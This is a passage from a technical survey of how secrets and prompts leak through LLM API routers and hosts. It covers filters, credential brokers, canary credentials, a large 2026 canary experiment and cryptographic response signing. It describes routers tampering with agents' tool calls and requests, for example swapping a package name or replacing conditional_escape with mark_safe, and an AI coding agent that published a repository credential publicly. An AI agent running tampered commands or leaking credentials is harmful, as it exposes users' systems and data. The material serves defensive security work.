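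A local tool can handle some problems of the second kind by checking the password and reporting only that it contains a character that needs escaping. Another option is to replace the value with a realistic fake. In a test on personal data, *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) reports that fakes preserved the meaning of text better than placeholders did, scoring 94.85% against 81.59% on an automatic measure of similarity. A fake password wouldn't contain the `@` that needs escaping unless the software copied it over, and if the software failed to restore the real password, a believable fake in a settings file would be harder to notice than `[DB_PASSWORD_1]`.

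Redaction also seems to lower the quality of answers. In Agyemang and colleagues' test on secret-heavy requests, a judge preferred the answer based on the unredacted request 80% of the time. But the test covered only 50 requests, the same 4-billion-parameter model wrote and judged the answers, and the comparison doesn't measure whether a coding agent could still finish its task.

Filters can also block canary credentials, planted keys that are useful only if they reach the router. Bifrost, another gateway, lets users list text fragments for its filter to ignore, which could let the planted keys through. Its documentation warns that a broad entry can hide real leaks.

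### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the keys and keeps them out of the conversation, whereas a filter has to find secrets that are already there. When the agent needs to contact a service, it sends the request to the broker, which adds the right key before forwarding it.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare that runs the broker on the same machine as each agent. The agent sends its GitHub or cloud requests to a local address, where the broker adds the key and limits the destinations, sizes and frequency of requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the broker but can't steal the keys.

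In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial broker made by their employer. The model picks the name of a connection, and the broker attaches the key only to requests for that connection's registered address. The researchers looked for the key in the agent's environment variables, in its files and in requests to unrelated services. All 16 checks gave the secure result, and a request to GitHub succeeded without the agent holding a key. A request to another service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the message, but the key didn't leak.

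Sixteen checks by the vendor's own staff amount to little more than a functional test. The researchers acknowledge the broker's limits. On their scale, it cuts the risk from a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the risk from a key with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. If the broker's GitHub key can delete projects, an intermediary can rewrite a tool call to request a deletion through the broker.

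A broker also doesn't protect a password in the settings file if the agent can open that file, so the developer has to move the password out of it. Even then, the protection depends on the computer being secure. felixbillieres, a security blogger who built a tool that keeps secrets from the model provider, notes that an attacker with full control of the computer can read the stored values from memory.

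### Making a copied key worth less

Some keys will get past every filter, so it helps if a stolen copy is of little use. An ordinary API key works for anyone who has it, from anywhere, until its owner cancels it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the service receiving such a key can't tell the intended agent from a compromised one.

*The Agent Access Model*, a paper by Silverlock published by Cloudflare, proposes giving each agent a credential that covers a single task and expires when the task ends. A reconciliation agent, for example, might get permission to read three database tables for ten minutes. Existing standards can do much of this. OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693) lets software trade a broad token for a narrower one. DPoP (RFC 9449) ties a token to a private key held by the agent's software, and each request must include a fresh proof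 made with that key. A router that copies the token from the conversation can't use it alone, because it can't produce the proof.

Short-lived credentials help most against thieves who are slow to use them. In a 2026 experiment with planted AWS keys, someone tested some of the stolen keys within hours, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. A key that lasted ten minutes would probably have expired by then, but a thief with an automated system could use it in seconds. Narrow permissions limit the damage whether the thief is slow or fast.

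Many services still don't support this. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials. Fifty-three percent used static keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, the family of standards that includes token exchange. For developers who have to use static keys, the programmer Simon Willison recommends that any key a coding agent can see belong to a non-production account with a strict spending limit.

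### The key to the router itself

The router always receives the access key that the developer uses to sign in to it. A filter can't remove this key, because the router would then refuse the request. A broker can hide the key from the agent but still has to send it to the router.

This matters little if the key works only at that router, which issued it and already knows it. The developer should still give it a spending limit and use it for nothing else, in case someone breaks into the router. The risk is greater when the developer gives the router their own provider key, because that key works directly at OpenAI or Anthropic. Any copy of it keeps working until the developer cancels the key with the provider, even if they have stopped using the router.

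## Canary credentials and what a trigger proves

The main way to detect passive copying is to plant a canary credential, a key or password with no legitimate use, and wait for someone to use it. If the canary appears in only one request and a stranger later tries it, the stranger almost certainly got it from that request.

Canary credentials are older than AI agents. Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides its users' internet addresses, passes traffic through several relays, and the last one, the exit relay, can read anything the user hasn't encrypted. Perry (2011), in *Exit snooping 'research'*, quotes a mailing-list contributor who wrote that there was "NO way to detect passive monitoring" without access to the monitor. Another contributor replied that he could set up a separate email account for each exit relay, log in once through that relay, and wait for a second login.

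Chakravarty, Polychronakis and colleagues ran decoy mail and web servers on this principle for more than 30 months and detected 18 cases of eavesdropping involving 14 exit relays. *Spoiled Onions* (2014) describes using the same method for ten months and finding ten relays whose operators had logged in with the bait credentials.

### Running a test

A developer who wants to test a router can do it in five steps:

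1. Create a new canary for each request.
2. Put it where an agent would normally find a key, such as the settings file of a dummy project.
3. Record which canary went into which request, with the router, the model and the time.
4. Watch for any use of the canary.
5. If someone uses it, stop using the route and replace every real secret that has passed through it.

A canary for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, has to be a genuine key so that AWS can link an attempted use to the key owner's account. It must also be harmless. The keys in Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) have no permissions and belong to Thinkst, a security company, so a thief can't use them to reach the developer's systems. *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) describes software that teams can use to make their own keys, each with a policy that denies all actions on all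 resources.

Each router needs its own canary, because if a key sent through two routers is used, the developer can't tell which one leaked it. Coding agents make this harder, because a canary that the agent reads early in a session appears in all later requests. If the router switches to another hosting company partway through the session, both companies receive the canary. The developer can handle this by sending single requests or by treating the whole session as one test.

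It also helps to create a few canaries that never leave the developer's machine. If someone uses one, the leak is probably on the machine or at the canary's supplier.

### Making the bait believable

An AWS canary has to include both halves of the key, as Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* notes, and the details around the key matter too. *PHANTOM* (2026) gives the example of a decoy with Amazon's `us-east-1` region and a generic user name. Its format is valid, but a skilled attacker would recognise it as a decoy because real credentials come with details specific to the organisation.

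One way to get those details right is to start with real traffic. Bowen, Kemerlis and colleagues call their approach "record, modify, replay" in *A System for Generating and Injecting Indistinguishable Network Decoys*. A developer could record an ordinary coding session, replace every live secret with a canary or an inert value, and send the result through the router. The developer's own secret filter has to let the canaries through, or the test won't detect theft even if the router steals secrets.

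### Watching and responding

When a thief tries one of Bourke and Grzelak's keys, AWS returns an error and logs the failed call. A program searches the logs for planted keys and sends an alert that includes where the key was planted and who is responsible for it, both recorded when the key was made. Thinkst's alerts also rely on Amazon's logs, which can delay them by 2 to 30 minutes, according to Thinkst's *How do I create an AWS API Key Canarytoken*.

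It is less clear how long to keep watching a canary credential. In an experiment described in SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, the security company Permiso deliberately published an AWS key on GitHub in 2024. Strangers began trying it within minutes, so a canary alert would have come on the first day, but heavy use started only about 40 days later, when they ran more than 75,000 prompts in two days. A router operator who has the only stolen copy of a key can wait longer, because he isn't competing with the people who constantly search GitHub for keys.

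Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* recommends isolating the affected systems after an alert, keeping the used canary for the investigation, and planting a new one immediately. Software can automate some of this. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a test on Google Cloud in which a gateway canceled an attacker's access because the attacker tried to log in to a decoy. The gateway refused the attacker's otherwise valid token 303 milliseconds after the login began, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

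If a router were the thief, the automatic response would have to be something different, such as switching the agent to another route and cancelling its real keys. Even a response within 303 milliseconds would come too late to keep the database password secret, because the router may have copied it weeks before anyone tried the canary.

### Links, logins, keys and money

How much a trigger proves depends partly on whether the canary triggers when a system opens it or only when someone tries to use it. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025) distinguishes tracking beacons, which contact the defender when someone opens a file or page, from canary credentials, which trigger only when someone tries to use them.

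| Canary | What triggers it | What the trigger proves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time web link | A system requests the link | A system had the text and followed the link | Whether a person read it, or an automated scanner opened it |
| Login for a decoy account | Someone signs in | Someone extracted the login and tried it | Who did it and where they got it |
| AWS key | AWS receives a call made with the key | Someone had both halves and tried them without permission | Whether they were checking the key or planned to do more |
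| Key to a wallet containing cryptocurrency | Money leaves the wallet | Someone stole the money | Who did it and where they got the key |

A fetched link is the weakest evidence, because a security scanner may open every link it encounters, and a model with a web-search tool may open one to answer the request. A visit during the request may therefore be innocent, but a visit a month later means that something kept the link, which matters if the provider promised not to store prompts. The absence of a visit proves little, because a beacon may not trigger if the thief reads the file offline (*WiP*, 2024).

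A used AWS key is much stronger evidence, because nobody needs to try a customer's key to forward a request. An alert from Thinkst includes the caller's IP address, the action they attempted and details of their software. The attempted action is probably the most useful. A call that only looks up the key's owner might come from an overzealous secret scanner at an honest company. Listing the account's files or creating a new user is harder to explain innocently.

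The other details are less reliable. An attacker can rent a server with an unrelated address and set software to report a false name. rud.is (2026) describes a scan that used the names of well-known AI crawlers, one after another.

Stealing from a planted cryptocurrency wallet leaves the clearest evidence of intent. The transfer also appears on a public blockchain, so the owner doesn't depend on a company's logs. But the owner has to put real money in the wallet and expect to lose it.

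### Canaries in the router market

Liu and colleagues planted AWS keys in traffic through the 428 routers they tested for rewriting. They counted a router if they later saw AWS activity that they could attribute to a key that had passed through it. Of the 400 free routers, 17 (4.3%) met this definition, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 6.7%. One free router also led to theft from a planted Ethereum wallet. The loss was under $50, according to Crosley.

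None of the 28 paid routers led to the use of either kind of canary, but the true rate for paid routers could be as high as about 10%, above the whole range for free routers.

The figure of 17 could undercount the routers whose traffic someone copied. If only half the thieves tried the AWS keys they found, there would have been about 34 such routers. The figure could also overcount dishonest operators. *The Cost of Proxies* points out that any hop behind a router could have leaked the key, and that an automated scanner could have tried it. Many free routers may buy access from the same suppliers, so one dishonest supplier could account for several of the 17. In that case, the confidence interval would be too narrow, because it treats each router as independent.

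### What silence proves

Suppose someone on the route reads the canary in a given request with probability *r*, and then uses it with probability *u*. The chance that the request produces a trigger is *ru*. Over *n* independent requests, the chance of at least one trigger is

P(at least one trigger) = 1 − (1 − *ru*)ⁿ

If *ru* is 1%, a test of 300 requests has a 95% chance of producing a trigger, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If 300 requests produce no trigger, the developer can be 95% confident that *ru* is at most about 1%.

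But the developer wants to know *r*, the share of requests that someone reads, and the test only limits *r* multiplied by *u*. The table shows how high *r* could be and still be consistent with a test of 300 requests in which no canary triggers.

| Chance that a thief uses a canary after reading it (*u*) | Highest plausible share of requests read (*r*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 20% |
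| 1% | 99% |

If thieves use one in 20 of the canaries they steal, someone could be reading up to a fifth of the requests even though no canary has triggered. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 6,000 requests without a trigger. If thieves use only one in 100, the test rules out almost nothing.

There seems to be no published estimate of *u* for thieves at routers. rud.is provides a rough clue from a different setting, where a bait AWS role issued 52 credentials across three waves of theft. AWS received and refused 25 calls from two attackers. Even if every call used a different credential, at least 27 went unused, which would put *u* below one half.

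The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that each request gives an independent chance of detection. One operator may read all 300 requests and make a single decision about whether to try any keys. If the chance that the operator has no interest in keys is 60%, the chance that no canary will trigger is at least 60%, whether the developer sends 300 requests or 30,000. Testing more routers tells the developer more about the market, but the problem remains for the router they want to use.

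An earlier study of website break-ins also shows that a trigger is strong evidence of a breach, while silence doesn't rule one out. UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Develop Simple Tool to Detect Website Data Breach* describes Tripwire, a system whose bot opened decoy accounts on websites. Gizmodo reports that the researchers monitored more than 2,300 sites and found that attackers had broken into 19. Joe DeBlasio, one of the researchers, said Tripwire couldn't catch every breach but had essentially no false positives.

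The security company Tracebit is more confident, calling the lack of a signal "a powerful indication that your environment remains uncompromised." That may be reasonable when the attacker is an intruder who has broken into a company's cloud account and needs keys to get further. Thinkst argues that such attackers have to try the keys they find, because ignoring them could mean missing a valuable opportunity. A router's operator has less need to try the keys, since prompts and source code can be valuable without them.

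### Finding the hop that leaked

A trigger on a route with four hops leaves four suspects, plus anyone who has broken into one of them. *Honey Onions* (2016) dealt with a similar problem on Tor. The researchers created hidden websites and told no one about them, so the only outsiders who could learn of a site were the relays that listed it in Tor's directory. Several relays listed each site, so a visit showed only that one of them was snooping. By combining the visits to many sites, they inferred that at least 110 relays were snooping.

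A developer can often get a clearer answer by sending matched requests, which are identical apart from the canary, over routes that differ in one hop. Suppose routers A and B both offer the same model, and both let the customer choose whether company X or company Y hosts it. The developer sends 300 requests over each of the four routes, with these invented results:

| Route | Requests | Canaries used |
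|---|---|---|
| A, then X | 300 | 9 |
| A, then Y | 300 | 0 |
| B, then X | 300 | 8 |
| B, then Y | 300 | 0 |

Keeping router A and changing the host from X to Y reduces the number of used canaries from nine to zero. If A were leaking, and 3% of its canaries led to a trigger whichever host it used, the chance of seeing no triggers from 300 canaries would be 0.97³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 9,000. Router B gives the same pattern. Keeping host X and changing the router makes almost no difference. The leak is therefore very likely at X, or somewhere that only traffic for X passes through, such as an undisclosed hop just in front of it.

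Fewer triggers would make the comparison much weaker. If the choice of host made no difference, each trigger would be equally likely to come from either one, and the chance that all *k* triggers came from the same host would be 2 × (½)ᵏ, which is 100% for one trigger, 50% for two and about 3% for six. The developer should also alternate between the routes. If all requests to X went out on Monday and all those to Y on Tuesday, a thief active only on Monday would make X look responsible.

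Even a clear result doesn't prove that X's staff stole anything. An outsider may have broken into X's servers, or X may have forwarded the requests to another company. The developer can reasonably stop using X in any of these cases, but shouldn't accuse it of theft on this evidence alone.

Matched routes also require more control than many developers have. The developer needs a router that lets them choose the host, or must buy access directly from a company further along the chain. The route may change without notice. *KeyPooling* examined five router programs and found that three could select a different provider account for every request. Two requests sent to the same address a second apart may therefore pass through different suppliers.

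Changing one element at a time has identified the cause of a related leak. *KeyPooling* and *CacheProbe* (2026) both examined routers that put several customers on one provider account, which let one customer detect traces of another's prompts in the provider's cache. When customers used their own provider keys, *KeyPooling* found the leak in none of five trials, and *CacheProbe* found no statistically significant sign of it on OpenRouter. The requests still went through the same router, so the shared keys were the cause.

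According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, the largest use of matched routes to detect stolen prompts so far is a 2026 study in which the security company Dragos sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers.

### Thieves who avoid the bait

A thief who can recognise canaries can use the real keys and avoid the canaries. Grafana Labs describes a break-in where the attacker stole a set of secrets and ran TruffleHog, a secret scanner, to find out which ones worked. TruffleHog checked a canary key with AWS, which triggered an alert. But TruffleHog recognises free canary keys without contacting AWS, so one of those would not have triggered an alert. A developer can check for this by running the same scanner on a spare canary before the test.

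Canaries can also sit among real credentials in everyday work. If there are *k* canaries and *m* real credentials, and a thief picks one at random, *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance of detection as

P(detection) = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

where *β* is the chance that the monitor misses a used canary. With one canary, four real keys and a 5% miss rate, the chance is 19%. With six canaries and four real keys, it is 57%. The formula doesn't apply to a thief who automatically tries every key, because that thief will try the canaries sooner or later. Nor does it apply if something gives the real keys away, such as a program in the same conversation that uses them and never touches the others. The chance of detection can then fall close to zero however many canaries there are.

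An operator who expects tests could also ignore keys from new customers, much as the router waited for 50 requests before rewriting a command. Planting canaries throughout normal use, not just in an initial audit, makes that tactic less effective. This doesn't help against an operator who stores the keys and tries them a year later, after the developer has stopped watching.

Source code is harder to protect this way because a thief can profit from it without logging in to anything. A link in a code comment will catch a thief only if someone opens it. Planted contact details work for some kinds of data. *CanaryTrap* (2020) gave third-party apps unique email addresses and watched for misuse, without needing the apps' cooperation. A company could add such addresses to a customer list, since anyone who steals the list will probably write to the people on it. They would not reveal the theft of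 an unpublished algorithm, because a competitor who copies it has no reason to contact anyone.

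## The 2026 experiment with two million seeded prompts

Liu and colleagues planted their keys mainly in traffic through free routers from public communities. Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos ran a much larger test on widely used AI services. HD Moore, its chief research officer and the creator of the penetration-testing toolkit Metasploit, led the work. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports that the team put canaries in two million prompts and found break-ins at three providers, stolen prompts, and companies that ignored customers' instructions not to keep their data.

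### How the team traced a request

Each prompt carried a web link, a login and an AWS key that existed nowhere else, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. The keys were genuine but belonged to an empty account. UA.News also lists links to private code repositories, as well as DNS names, which computers use to find each other on the internet. Looking up a planted DNS name leaves a record, so it can expose a reader who never opens a page. Each secret went into one request to one provider.

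The team also had to find out where the requests went. Network engineers have a tool called traceroute that lists the machines between two points on the internet. Moore's team built a rough equivalent for AI services from two kinds of evidence:

- **Nested error messages.** When a hosting company refuses a request, the router may wrap the host's error message inside its own. A reseller's error that contains an aggregator's error, which in turn contains a host's error, reveals all three hops.
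- **Image fetches.** A prompt can include an image as a web address. Whichever system downloads the image has to contact the server that holds it, and the server records that system's internet address.

Under30CEO reports that the team mapped roughly 2,000 routes this way, and that hundreds of them included a system the team could not identify. These systems may be harmless, such as a cloud company's load balancer, but customers can't check the privacy policy of a company they can't name. The map may also miss some hops, because neither technique would detect one that writes its own error messages and doesn't download images.

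### Break-ins at three or more hosts

Intruders had broken into at least three companies that host models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, gives the most detailed account and says that none of the three knew until Dragos contacted them. The earliest break-in dates from mid-July.

In the largest case, the intruders took around 200 AWS keys in the second half of October and used them to make tens of thousands of calls to AWS. They made at least 100 calls per key on average, so software probably made most of the calls. The intruders used some calls to list stored files and search the two AWS services where customers keep passwords and settings. They used others to try to switch on paid AI models, or to create user accounts that would still work after the owner cancelled the stolen key.

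Moore could also tell roughly where in the host's system the copying took place, because some of the stolen requests never reached a model. A hosting company typically handles a request in four stages:

1. Its front end receives the request and decrypts it.
2. The front end checks the customer's access key, credit and settings, and rejects the request if anything is wrong.
3. It passes an accepted request to a server that runs the model.
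4. That server generates the reply.

An intruder who controlled only a model server would never receive a request rejected at stage 2. Canaries from rejected requests triggered anyway, so the intruder must have copied those requests at the entry point or found them in a log kept there. A router in front of the host would also have the rejected requests, and ruling it out requires canaries that reached the same host by other routes.

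According to Cornelißen, the intruder copied every request during some periods in late October, which fits a position at the entry point, where all the traffic passes. Moore could know that every test request had been copied only if something from each one triggered, so this intruder used almost everything it copied. That is a rare clue to how readily a thief uses stolen secrets. Intruders that used fewer of them may have gone unnoticed, which is a good reason to read "at least three" as a minimum.

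From 1 November the same intruder also used ARTEX, an open-source program in which AI agents look for security weaknesses. Dragos recommends watching for two names the program sends when it connects to a server, `artex-agent` and `artex-judge-r121`, although an attacker can easily change them.

Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes another use of ARTEX in the same weeks. Amazon found agents that stole keys from exposed AI software, including LiteLLM, and used them to make the model requests they needed to find more keys. The intruder in Moore's largest case also tried to enable AI models in other people's accounts. This similarity may indicate a link between the cases, but anyone can download ARTEX, and Amazon attributes the activity it found to several groups.

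### Sellers who read the prompts

Some of the prompt theft required no break-in. One marketplace for model access sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Cornelißen reports that some sellers offered models cheaply and logged the requests they received.

Dragos then saw people on home internet connections open the planted links in a browser. They also used the planted passwords by hand to log in to the decoy servers as root, the account with full control of a machine. The team used matched routes to link this activity to particular sellers. A separate router passed part of its traffic to the same marketplace without telling its customers, so a developer could use the marketplace without choosing to.

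The marketplace's rules reward this behaviour because a seller who can make money from the prompts can charge less than an honest competitor and so attract more prompts. Dragos also says that some of the cheap capacity runs on stolen keys, which would lower a dishonest seller's costs further.

The sellers used the marketplace's standard logging and didn't bypass any of its controls, according to Cybernews. Logging alone may therefore have been within the rules, but no logging policy could allow a seller to try a customer's password on the customer's server. The experiment can't show how many other sellers logged prompts without using the canaries.

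### Requests marked for zero data retention

Many providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and responses. ZDR is a contractual setting rather than a technical barrier, so the provider still receives requests in plaintext. Customers can usually turn it on for an account or for individual requests.

The ZDR setting did not prevent theft by intruders. Requests marked for ZDR were among those stolen in two of the break-ins. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes the remark that "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". A host can delete every request as soon as it has answered and still lose them all to an intruder who copies them on arrival.

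Between July and October, a Chinese AI developer's systems fetched the planted links from more than half of the requests sent to its models, UA.News reports. Among requests marked for ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds. Marking a request didn't keep its text away from those systems. The marking probably didn't cause the higher share either, since the marked requests may have taken different routes from the others.

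Some of these requests had gone to US companies that resold the developer's models. A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't need to send customers' prompts to the model's developer, so either those companies or an intermediary behind them must have passed the text on. Cybernews quotes Moore's explanation that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The developer may never have received the customer's instruction.

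An immediate fetch doesn't prove that anyone stored the prompt, but some visits came much later:

- One link appeared in a company chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the request. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Chat apps sometimes load links automatically to show a preview, so six people may not have clicked, but somebody or something had kept the link for more than three weeks.
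- A large US provider fetched a link more than two months after a single request to its search service.
- Links in requests marked for ZDR received visits several days later, according to *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt*.

The visits to links in marked requests are the most direct evidence on whether the promise was kept, because some party on the route must have stored text that the customer had asked nobody to store. The visits don't show which party stored it. The first company may have kept its own promise but forwarded the request to another company that had made none.

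Customers may, however, have agreed to the storage of unmarked requests. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, records that OpenRouter updated its policy in July 2026. Under the new text, model providers may train on customers' inputs unless the customer picks a provider that commits not to. A late visit to a link from an unmarked request might therefore break no promise to the customer, even if it surprises them.

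### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter acted three days after Moore's post. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announces that it removed three providers and notified all the customers it thought might be affected. It also withdrew the ZDR label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is a provider's entry point for a particular model). Some belonged to providers the researchers had flagged, but others lost the label as a precaution, so not all 125 had necessarily broken a promise.

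*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, adds that an endpoint must pass validation before it regains the label. OpenRouter is adapting Moore's method to keep testing its providers. Before this, the label evidently didn't depend on a test of where requests went.

OpenRouter also states that the findings "did not show any breach or unauthorized access of OpenRouter". This wording is suitably narrow, because an untriggered canary doesn't prove that nobody read it.

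News reports disagree about which providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, both relying on BleepingComputer, name Together AI, Phala and Novita. Cornelißen and Network Security Magazine say OpenRouter did not name the providers.

OpenRouter's own statement supports the second version. OpenRouter gives the number of providers it removed without naming them, and keeps a separate list of security announcements from providers. The reports that give names probably mistook companies with announcements for the removed ones. The anoni.net article says that OpenRouter still hadn't identified the three on 1 December, so the names remain unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the removed companies are the ones where Moore's team found intruders.

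### What the providers admitted

Together AI, Phala and Novita have each described an incident, and the incidents have little in common.

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns some of the prompts that customers sent to its hosted models in June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, writes that the company had saved samples of customers' prompts in a private repository for software testing. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in public code on GitHub. An outsider used the credential to download the samples, which came mainly from four days and included five of the researchers' decoys. The outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

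The outsider took saved copies of prompts, so storing fewer prompts would have limited the theft. Together AI has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts. This setting reduces the damage from a leaked archive, provided the company honours it.

An intruder took over a Phala server that was running without its full security protections, and could read live requests to a DeepSeek model as the server processed them. Cornelißen dates the exposure from 21 October to 8 November. ENTER.CO gives 21 to 22 October, possibly lasting until 8 November, which suggests that the longer period is the outer limit. These dates overlap with the largest break-in in Moore's study, but that isn't enough to identify Phala as the host. Control of a model server also wouldn't easily explain the theft of requests rejected before any model ran.

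Novita reported a routing mistake and no intruder. It sent some requests for models made by MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, to MiniMax's own service, where parties outside the agreement with the customer could have read or stored them. According to ENTER.CO, this lasted from 28 May to 11 November.

Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* names MiniMax as the harmful provider in two cases, citing Ars Technica, but Cornelißen says that Dragos named no companies. Novita's mistake shows one way prompts could reach MiniMax unexpectedly, but it doesn't establish that MiniMax's systems opened the planted links or that MiniMax stole any keys.

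Only Together AI and Phala described unauthorized access to their own systems. Even if Moore's count includes both hosts, these three accounts leave at least one more break-in unexplained. A fourth company, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models from OpenRouter after what ENTER.CO describes as an incident with a third party.

### Theft, breach, misrouting and permitted logging

Coverage of the study uses "leak" for several different things. A breach means an outsider got into a system, and theft means someone took or used secrets without permission. Misrouting means a request went to a company that should not have received it. Permitted logging is storage the customer's terms allow, even if few customers have read them.

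| Party | What the evidence establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders at three or more unnamed hosts | Breach and theft; they copied requests and used the keys | Who they are and which hosts they entered |
| Some marketplace sellers | They logged prompts, and people later tried passwords from them | How many sellers did this, and whether the sellers tried the passwords themselves |
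| The router that used the marketplace | Undisclosed forwarding | Whether its operator knew that sellers read prompts |
| The Chinese AI developer | Its systems received prompts and opened their links, including links from requests marked for ZDR | Whether it received the customers' privacy instructions, and what it did with the text |
| Together AI | Breach and theft of stored samples, by its own account | Whether it is one of the hosts in Moore's count |
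| Phala | Breach of a server, by its own account | Which requests the intruder kept |
| Novita | Misrouting, by its own account | Whether anyone read or stored the requests |
| Providers that kept unmarked requests | Storage that their terms may permit | Which terms applied to each request |

### How far the results reach

Dragos is a security company, so it gains from news of security failures, and it published the study on its own blog without peer review. But the central finding has good outside support. Together AI found the researchers' decoys among its stolen samples, and it had little to gain from announcing this. OpenRouter investigated and removed three of its suppliers.

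The theft rate at the affected host can't be calculated because the number of prompts sent there isn't reported. The intruder stole about 200 keys from two million prompts, or 0.01%, but if only 200 prompts went to that host, the intruder took every key sent there. The results for the Chinese developer are more useful because they are reported as shares of the requests sent to its models, though the number of requests also matters.

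The results also don't show the risk on a typical route. Moore's team tested routers, resellers and a marketplace where the cheapest seller wins, while a company that buys directly from a large provider sends its traffic through fewer intermediaries. Two million prompts spread evenly over 2,000 routes would be 1,000 per route, but an intruder who copied traffic only on certain days could still miss every prompt the team sent on that route.

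The count also leaves out any triggers that came after publication. Moore published on 19 November, so a prompt sent on 1 November had been observed for only 18 days. The team would not yet have seen a visit like the one that came 24 days after its request, or a fetch two months later. Network Security Magazine reports that strangers were still using the planted keys and links in mid-November, so prompts that looked safe when the study appeared may still produce triggers.

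### What the client would have seen

None of these thefts required changing a reply, so a policy gate or an anomaly screen on the developer's machine would not have detected them. The three hosting companies could inspect their own servers but did not notice the intruders until Dragos told them.

Client-side software could have helped in two limited ways. A secret filter could have removed the AWS keys, though probably not the planted links and server names. Moore's method of reading nested error messages could have revealed an undisclosed hop, but not whether anyone there had kept a copy.

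## Signed responses and sealed routers

Two cryptographic proposals would reduce what a dishonest router can do. Liu and colleagues proposed that model providers sign their responses, so that a router could no longer change a tool call without the client noticing. Xie and colleagues built a sealed router, AEGIS, whose forwarding code runs in an enclave, a processor-isolated area whose memory the operator can't read. This would also prevent the operator from copying the requests. This AEGIS is unrelated to the tool-call firewall of the same name by Yuan and colleagues, described earlier.

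### What the provider would sign

The signature scheme resembles DKIM, which lets a mail server sign an email so the recipient can check which domain sent it. The provider signs with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key before running any tool call. Crosley lists five signed fields: the model's name, the tool's name, the tool's arguments, the finish reason (why the model stopped writing), and a nonce (a random number the client picks for each request).

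Suppose the model returns a command that installs `requests`, and the router swaps in the attacker's package.

| Field | What the provider signed | What the client received |
|---|---|---|
| Model | `model-a` | `model-a` |
| Tool | `shell` | `shell` |
| Arguments | `pip install requests` | `pip install reqeusts` |
| Finish reason | Tool call | Tool call |
| Nonce | `4821` | `4821` |

The client checks the signature against the right-hand column. The arguments differ, so the check fails and the client refuses to run the command. The router can't sign the new version because it doesn't have the private key. An old signature won't work because it covers a different nonce. The router could delete the signature, so the client has to know in advance that this provider always signs, and treat a missing signature as a failure.

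The signature check detects an altered command even when the command looks harmless. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on a real bug in Django, a framework for building websites, with Claude Code as the agent. The model's code called `conditional_escape`, which makes untrusted text safe to show on a web page. The relay changed that to `mark_safe`, which skips the protection and reopens a security hole. All the unit tests still passed, but the signature check rejected the edit. A list of approved domains and packages would not have caught it, because the edit involved neither.

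### A working version

Their system, sign-c, puts a signing gateway in front of the model and a small checking program beside the agent. Honest relays often reorder fields or change the spacing in a response, which would break a signature over the exact text. The gateway therefore reduces the response to its tool calls and finish reason, written in a standard form, and signs the following:

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

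Here *s* is the session, *t* is the turn within it, *q* is the request, and *c* is the part of the response that determines what the agent does. The function κ puts each into standard form, and H is a hash.

Including the request closes a gap in the five-field version, where a router could add its own instruction to the request and the provider would sign whatever harmful tool call the model produced. In Luo and colleagues' tests on one benchmark of agent tasks, altering the request redirected the agent 98.9% of the time, compared with 89.1% for altering the response. In sign-c, the checking program also signs each outgoing request, so the gateway can reject one that the router has changed.

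The system rejected every altered response in the tests and accepted all 694 unaltered ones from AgentDojo. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call. But the tests on honest traffic covered only reordered fields and changed spacing. They didn't cover streamed responses that a relay reassembles, or conversion between providers' formats, which is a common reason to use a router. The signature also doesn't cover ordinary prose, so a router could still edit an explanation to tell the developer to run a command by hand.

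### Why a copied password passes the check

Response signing doesn't protect the database password. A router that copies the password without changing anything still returns the provider's genuine response, so the signature is valid, just as it would be with an honest router. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that signing can't prevent this theft, because the secret is exposed before the provider can act.

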